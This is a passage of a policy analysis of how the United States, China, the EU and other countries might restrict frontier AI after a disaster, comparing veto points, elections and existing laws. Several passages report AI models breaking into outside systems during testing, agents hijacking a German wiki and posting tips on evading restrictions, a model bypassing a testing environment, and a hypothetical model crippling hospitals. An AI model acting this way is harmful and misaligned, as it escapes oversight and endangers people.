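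A few winners did campaign on frontier AI. Abdul El-Sayed, the new senator from Michigan, wants a cabinet-level AI agency and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Manny Rutinel, who beat Evans in Colorado, sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill. They could matter after a disaster because they have proposals and a reason to promote them, even if most of their voters chose them for other reasons.

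The election also weakened the threat that industry money poses to legislators. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and has just over $20 million left, and in October OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Olson's theory predicts that a concentrated industry will outspend the public. On data centers, a political party overcame that disadvantage by paying for the campaign itself.

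### Who has to agree to a federal law

A bill normally goes through a committee in each chamber, and the chair can stop it by refusing to schedule a vote. Democrats will chair these committees from January 2027, which should make restrictions easier to pass and harder to weaken.

Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. If Democrats have exactly 54 seats and all vote together, they need six Republicans. The president can then veto the bill, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, including 13 Republicans. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule, but Trump could still veto an AI bill.

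Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto", adding that "at some point we'll probably make deals". Londono (2026) predicts in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that the veto will rule out heavy regulation but leave room for light rules. This is a reasonable forecast of what Trump would accept without a disaster. In Tsebelis's theory, the effect of a disaster would depend mainly on how far it moved Trump and the sixtieth senator, since most Democrats already want more regulation than they can pass.

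Trump's record suggests that he would be more willing to restrict AI for national security than to limit data center construction. In August he wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor". But his administration imposed the June export controls. Bullock reports that the administration also created a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models' hacking abilities before release, and that officials considered mandatory licensing like that for new drugs. An AI disaster that looked like an attack on the country would therefore be more likely to change his position than one that put people out of work.

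Democrats could also attach an AI rule to one of the twelve annual spending bills. Trump could veto the bill, but he would risk shutting down part of the government. This tactic would work much better for a short rule, such as a requirement to report incidents, than for a licensing system that would need its own agency and budget.

Many Republicans and much of the industry want an end to separate state laws in return for federal rules. In June, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years. Bullock considered it the best federal framework proposed so far but harmful as written, because courts might let it override far more than the three frontier laws. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought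 it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The FRONTIER Act, by the same sponsors, overrides less state law.

The obstacles in Congress also protect these state laws, because removing them would take 60 senators and a president's signature. A disaster would probably make Democrats less willing to give up the state laws unless they got much stronger federal rules in exchange.

### States and courts

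Illinois passed its AI law by 110 to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Large developers will have to disclose their safety practices, report major incidents and undergo independent audits. But the maximum penalty is $3 million, even for repeated violations, and the audits begin only in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026).

Rules like these can be easy to satisfy on paper. Bullock reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, meets California's requirements with a document that describes its safety practices superficially. In Illinois, the developer will choose and pay its own auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient.

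After a disaster, a state could restrict AI without needing 60 votes in the Senate or Trump's approval. A legislature and governor from the same party could tighten an existing law within weeks, and few developers would want to give up 40% of the national market to avoid it. But a state could hardly impose a national halt. A developer could train its models elsewhere, and would probably argue in court that one state cannot regulate the whole country's industry.

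Courts could also restrict AI, and a lawsuit filed in November 2026 asks one to halt frontier development. In principle, a single judge could order a temporary halt that Congress would not pass, much as one Japanese court shut down two reactors. But higher courts could lift the order within days, so the lawsuit is more likely to produce damaging documents and publicity than a lasting halt.

### The same disaster in February 2027 and September 2028

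Suppose a frontier model spreads through hospital computers in a dozen states, shuts them down for three days and causes hundreds of deaths. Investigators quickly identify the model and its developer. The table compares what would happen if this began on 15 February 2027 or on 15 September 2028.

| | 15 February 2027 | 15 September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Next federal election | In nearly 21 months | In 53 days |
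| Trump's remaining time in office | 23 months | 4 months |
| Time before unfinished bills expire | Over 22 months | Less than 4 months |
| State legislatures | Most in session | Most adjourned until January |

The first response would probably be the same on either date. The administration would press the developer to take the model offline and, if necessary, issue an order like the one in June. Neither step needs a vote in Congress. The company would have little reason to resist, because hospitals would be disconnecting the model anyway.

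In February 2027 the next step would be a bill. Committees could start from the Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts, which their sponsors would have to reintroduce because unfinished bills expire in January. The House could pass one by spring. In the Senate, Democrats would look for votes from six Republicans, most of whom would not be up for election for at least 21 months. Trump would not run again, though he might worry about his party and his reputation.

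Electoral pressure would be weak, but Congress would have plenty of time. If Trump signed a law in July 2027 that kept the FRONTIER Act's 180-day deadline for the main rules, those rules would be ready around January 2028. State legislatures could act sooner. The industry's best strategy would be to support modest reporting rules early and then wait for the public to lose interest in anything stricter.

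In September 2028, every House member, about a third of the Senate and the candidates to succeed Trump would be running for office. Candidates would have strong reasons to promise action, but Congress would have little time to legislate because it usually breaks in October so members can campaign. Democrats might also prefer to keep the issue for the election rather than let Trump sign a popular bill. The few national elections held within weeks of a nuclear accident did not bring major changes.

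A disaster in February 2027 is therefore more likely to produce a federal law within a year, while one in September 2028 is more likely to produce executive orders and campaign promises first. The later disaster could eventually lead to stricter limits, because a president elected on those promises would replace the current president, who is now the strongest constraint on Congress. If the winner opposed limits, it could lead to none.

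New safety rules are likely in both cases because they would let the industry keep operating, give politicians something to show voters, and resemble what several states already require. A temporary ban on the model involved, or on letting any AI system control hospital computers without supervision, is also likely.

A halt to all frontier training is much less likely on either date. The export controls used in June restrict foreigners' access and would not by themselves stop a company's American staff from training new models. A lasting halt would probably need a new law. For it to pass, six Republican senators and the president would have to accept large losses for American companies while foreign developers kept training. They could become more willing to do so if models from several developers failed in the same way, because banning one company's model would then leave the danger in place.

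## What would favor or block AI restrictions in China, Europe and other producers

China's leaders could order a halt to frontier AI training without winning over an opposition party or an independent court. The European Union (EU) already has a law that lets officials order a model off the market. Neither faces anything like the 60-vote rule that makes a broad federal law so unlikely in the United States, though either might still not want to restrict AI.

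### How quickly China can stop and restart

China's State Council paused nuclear approvals five days after the earthquake in Japan, without a vote in parliament. When approvals resumed, the government at first allowed new plants only on the coast. More than a decade later, China still had no inland nuclear plants, so part of the temporary pause had become a lasting restriction without a phase-out law.

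China also gave up little by pausing. Nuclear power supplied 2% of its electricity, coal could supply more, and no rival country gained much from the delay. The case is therefore strong evidence that the Chinese government can stop a technology within days, but weaker evidence that it would stop one it considers vital.

For AI, the government could use its registration system in the same way. Since August 2023, companies have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI that could influence opinion or mobilize people (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). After a disaster, regulators could stop accepting new registrations and leave existing services running. They did this to video games, freezing licenses for new titles for about nine months in 2018 and again in 2021–22.

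Such a freeze would delay new products more than new abilities, because a company could keep training models and using them internally. The American models that broke into outside systems in 2026 were being tested when they did so, and a rule about public services would not have stopped them. The Chinese government would need to issue a new order to halt training. In late 2025 a senior Chinese legal scholar argued that the central government should have authority to pause AI systems that pose existential risks, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. This suggests that existing law does not clearly grant that authority, although the lack of a statute did not delay the nuclear pause.

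### China's rules for severe AI incidents

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The standards committee TC260 published draft guidelines on AI emergencies in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues report that the guidelines sort incidents into ten types and four severity levels, and set out how companies should prepare, monitor, respond and recover.

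The guidelines mostly concern what happens once a service is running. Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and recommend requiring developers to test for catastrophic risks. The cybersecurity police made a similar complaint in December 2026 after inspecting registered models. They found that most operators concentrated on preventing unacceptable output and had no verifiable control over how people used the output and data. The police warned that registration is an entry procedure and does not prove that a model is safe, according to 每日经济新闻's *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026).

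Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are newer. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), guidelines from May 2026 tell developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. They also name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The guidelines came out before OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, so that disclosure can't have caused them.

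China is further from passing a general AI law. Its legislature has put AI legislation on its preliminary agenda, and three groups of scholars have published drafts. But two articles in state media in April 2026 argued against a single law, one because conditions were "not ripe", according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

### Why Beijing might not want a halt

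The Chinese state has a large stake in AI. A State Council plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. When the US government told its civilian agencies in October 2026 to stop using Chinese AI, China's commerce ministry publicly defended Chinese AI companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The latest version of the national safety framework, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), makes promoting AI innovation the first priority, but it also warns that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could outrun human control.

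Companies can influence Chinese policy without elections or lawsuits. A December 2025 draft rule on AI companions would have required a human to take over a conversation when a user seemed suicidal. The final rule covers fewer services and requires only "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. AI Safety in China concludes that regulators dropped requirements that companies would have struggled to meet at scale, but strengthened protections for children. China has fewer formal veto points than the United States, but its agencies still have to negotiate with one another. Five agencies jointly issued the companion rule, and ten institutions issued another on ethics reviews.

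China leaves little room for independent opposition. In August 2026 police publicized 14 cases of online rumors about businesses, several involving claims that self-driving systems had hit or killed people (Xinhua's *China highlights AI-related content in crackdown on online rumors targeting businesses* (2026)). The police said the claims were false, but someone who had seen a real accident might still hesitate to report it, and a campaign would struggle to start without such reports. Scholars and engineers can argue for safety rules as long as they address the government and don't organize the public against it.

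China's leaders face no pressure from elections. The closest equivalent to an election is the Communist Party's next congress, due in autumn 2027, when the party chooses its leadership. A disaster shortly before the congress could make officials more cautious, but it could also make them more determined to hide the problem.

China has several strong developers, so customers could switch if the government withdrew one company's model, as they could in the United States. If it withdrew every Chinese developer's model, the main alternatives would be older models or American ones, and the government regards American models as a security risk.

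After the American incidents, Chinese officials mostly warned about American AI. State Security Minister Chen Yixin wrote in September that advanced US models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Four days later, his ministry described how OpenAI agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki and posted more than 10,000 messages, including tips on evading restrictions (Global Times, *Chinese security authorities warn of evolving risks as AI agents hijack website*, 2026). A disaster caused by a foreign model could therefore strengthen the argument for Chinese AI, but one caused by a Chinese model would be harder to use this way, especially if it threatened the party's control. In his essay, Chen listed the security of the political regime among six main risks from AI (Rao, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, 2026).

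China also rejected calls from American AI executives to slow down. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by US companies (The News International, *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?*, 2026). When President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold talks and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither agreed to slow anything down (SCSP, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026). The channel restricts nothing, but it could help with a mutual halt, which would require each side to know what had gone wrong in the other's laboratories.

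### What the EU's AI Act already allows

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates both particular uses of AI and general-purpose models. In mid-2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, amended it through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table below shows the changes. The current dates come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026.

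| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| New bans, including on sexual deepfakes made without consent | Not in the Act | December 2026 |

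The postponed rules concern what people use AI for, while the rules most relevant to a frontier developer took effect on time. These require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The voluntary code that explains how to comply gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

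The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The power to withdraw a model is the greater threat, because a company that made a fifth of its sales in the EU would lose as much revenue as the maximum fine after about 55 days without that market.

Because the Act is in force, loosening it requires the Commission to propose a change and both Parliament and the Council to accept it. In 2026 all three agreed to a delay. They were under pressure because the rules for high-risk uses were due to apply that August and the standards meant to explain how to comply were not ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the EU only bought itself time. The episode also shows that having restrictions already in law offers limited protection when every institution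 that could block a change wants to loosen them. The new dates are still one to two years away, which leaves time for another delay.

### The Commission's response to the 2026 incidents

On 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission's AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' break-ins, after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic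 replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

None of this restricts AI yet, and the process has been slow. More than four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure and the plan for formal investigations, while the US government forced two models offline in a day. The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and the models were being tested. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned this reading. A disaster involving a model already on sale would avoid most of that dispute. The Commission could then act for all 27 countries at once, as the EU's aviation regulator did with the 737 MAX.

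European companies have a smaller stake in frontier AI than American or Chinese ones, so restricting the leading models would mostly reduce foreign developers' revenue, but European users would lose access to them. The European Commission also wants industry to adopt AI faster and appointed a special envoy for industrial AI in June 2026.

The opposition has allies in the European Parliament but little power. Green parties and their allies won about 7% of the seats in 2024. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil-society groups, two members of Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in November 2026 to use the Commission's full powers, including removing models from the market. The Commission would therefore already have a proposal to act on after a disaster, but there is no sign yet of a mass movement like the one against nuclear power in Germany.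 The next European election is in 2029, so until then voters would have to apply pressure through their national governments.

### France has a developer to protect

France is home to Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large language models. In November 2023, while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Blocking a law in the Council normally takes at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population. These three have about 47%, so they would need only one more country to block stricter rules after a disaster.

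Mistral could also make France more willing to restrict the company's competitors. A rule that applied only to the largest models might restrict American companies but not Mistral, which would then gain customers. French politicians could support such a rule as both a safety measure and a way to depend less on the United States, but they would have much less reason to support one that also covered Mistral.

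France votes for a new president in April 2027, and Emmanuel Macron can't run for a third consecutive term. A disaster in February would leave candidates about two months to take a position. Elections held that soon after earlier nuclear accidents brought no major changes, so the new president's first months may matter more than the campaign. French supporters of AI safety have at least one organized group, CeSIA, which helped write the open letter to EU leaders. But France can't decide alone, because only the Commission can enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

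### Britain, Japan and South Korea

Google DeepMind is based in London, but its American owner receives most of the profits, so Britain's stake is mainly in jobs, research and investment. The Labour government promised in 2024 to put binding requirements on the most powerful models, but had not published a bill by the start of 2026. Its AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot license them, reported in August 2026 that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had bypassed one of its testing environments. Britain's cybersecurity agency later warned that China would probably use AI for frequent hacking by 2028, according to Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026). More than 100 British parliamentarians supported the campaign group ControlAI by the end of 2025, though no governing party had adopted its demands. A government with a majority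 could pass a law quickly, but it does not have to hold a general election until August 2029.

Japan's stake in AI is mostly in investment and supplies. SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest investors, and other Japanese companies make equipment and materials for chip factories. Japan's 2025 AI law promotes the technology and asks companies to cooperate with the government, but sets no fines. The most visible organized complaints have come from publishers and animation studios, which want to stop AI companies from copying their work and would gain little from a halt to training. Japan's workforce is shrinking, so replacing AI with human workers would be especially hard. The next election with a fixed date is the upper house election in summer 2028. Japan is therefore unlikely to be the first country to restrict frontier AI, although its nuclear history shows that safety reviews and local objections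 can stop a technology the national government supports.

South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need, and the government funds a competition to build Korean frontier models. The country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Its safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Officials could strengthen the law after a disaster, but it hardly restrains a large company now. Unions are the most likely opponents of AI. In January 2026 Hyundai's union said it would not allow any humanoid robots into the company's factories without an agreement. The next parliamentary election is in April 2028.

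### Taiwan and the Netherlands supply the chips

Every leading AI developer depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands, though neither country has a leading developer of its own. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns on those chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines.

Chip producers' stake in AI depends on how much AI the rest of the world builds. Taiwan could ban an AI model at home with little effect on TSMC. If it stopped selling AI chips, it would damage its most important industry and anger the United States, on which it relies for protection against China. Taiwan elects a president and legislature in January 2028, but a candidate could promise strict rules for chatbots without mentioning chip exports. The president's party and the opposition-controlled legislature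 would also have to agree on any new law.

The Dutch government can already restrict the supply of chipmaking machines, because ASML needs a license to export its most advanced ones. It has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. But it imposed that restriction under American pressure and for military reasons, so the restriction is weak evidence of what it would do after an AI accident. ASML, which has been Mistral's largest shareholder since 2025, would oppose a broader ban. Dutch provincial elections in March 2027 will determine who sits in the Senate, which can reject laws, but officials can refuse an export license without a Senate vote. As in France, the Commission handles the AI Act's response to the 2026 incidents.

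### The five factors side by side

The table below is based on a hypothetical AI disaster in February 2027. It shows whether each factor would favor or block a limit on frontier AI that goes beyond reporting rules. For Taiwan and the Netherlands, the limit would be on exports of chips and chipmaking machines.

| Country | Industrial stake | Substitutes | Opposition | Veto points and default | Electoral timing |
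|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Blocks | Blocks | Unclear | Blocks | Blocks |
| China | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Favors | Unclear |
| European Union | Favors | Unclear | Unclear | Favors | Blocks |
| France | Blocks | Unclear | Unclear | Favors | Unclear |
| United Kingdom | Unclear | Blocks | Unclear | Favors | Blocks |
| Japan | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Unclear | Blocks |
| South Korea | Blocks | Blocks | Unclear | Favors | Unclear |
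| Taiwan | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks | Favors |
| Netherlands | Blocks | Unclear | Unclear | Favors | Unclear |

These entries are judgments, and adding them up would be a mistake because the factors don't matter equally. "Favors" in the fifth column means only that a government could act without much new agreement. China and the EU have the same entry there, China because its leaders can change the rules easily and the EU because the Commission can use existing rules.

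A smaller restriction would also change the entries for substitutes. A temporary ban on only the model that caused the disaster is plausible nearly everywhere.

### Can a country without frontier developers restrict more than use at home?

Italy tried a ban on use in March 2023, when its data-protection authority made OpenAI stop processing Italians' data and the company blocked ChatGPT in the country. The service returned about four weeks later, after OpenAI added age checks and gave users more control over their data. Italy, which had no frontier developer, changed how a foreign company treated its users but did not affect which models OpenAI trained.

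A government can use access to its market to impose costs on a developer up to roughly what that access is worth, so a large market can demand more. If a developer earns $4 billion a year in profit from the EU and the Commission requires safety tests that cost $500 million, the developer will probably comply. Customers elsewhere benefit too, because the developer needs to test a model only once. But if the Commission demanded a halt to training that would cost the company $30 billion, the company would do better to leave Europe. Several countries acting together could impose more, which is one reason for the EU to seek a global agreement. Uuk reports that the EU renewed that effort after the US midterms.

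Suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines can directly affect AI training in any country, but only slowly. If ASML stopped deliveries, chip factories would keep using the machines they have, and developers would keep training on the chips they own. A supplier also risks retaliation. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, in autumn 2025, China blocked exports of the company's chips and carmakers began to run short. The Dutch government suspended its order within weeks.

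A ban on use also gives little protection against models running abroad. The OpenAI agents that took over the German wiki had no German customer, so Germany could not have kept them out by banning its citizens from using them.
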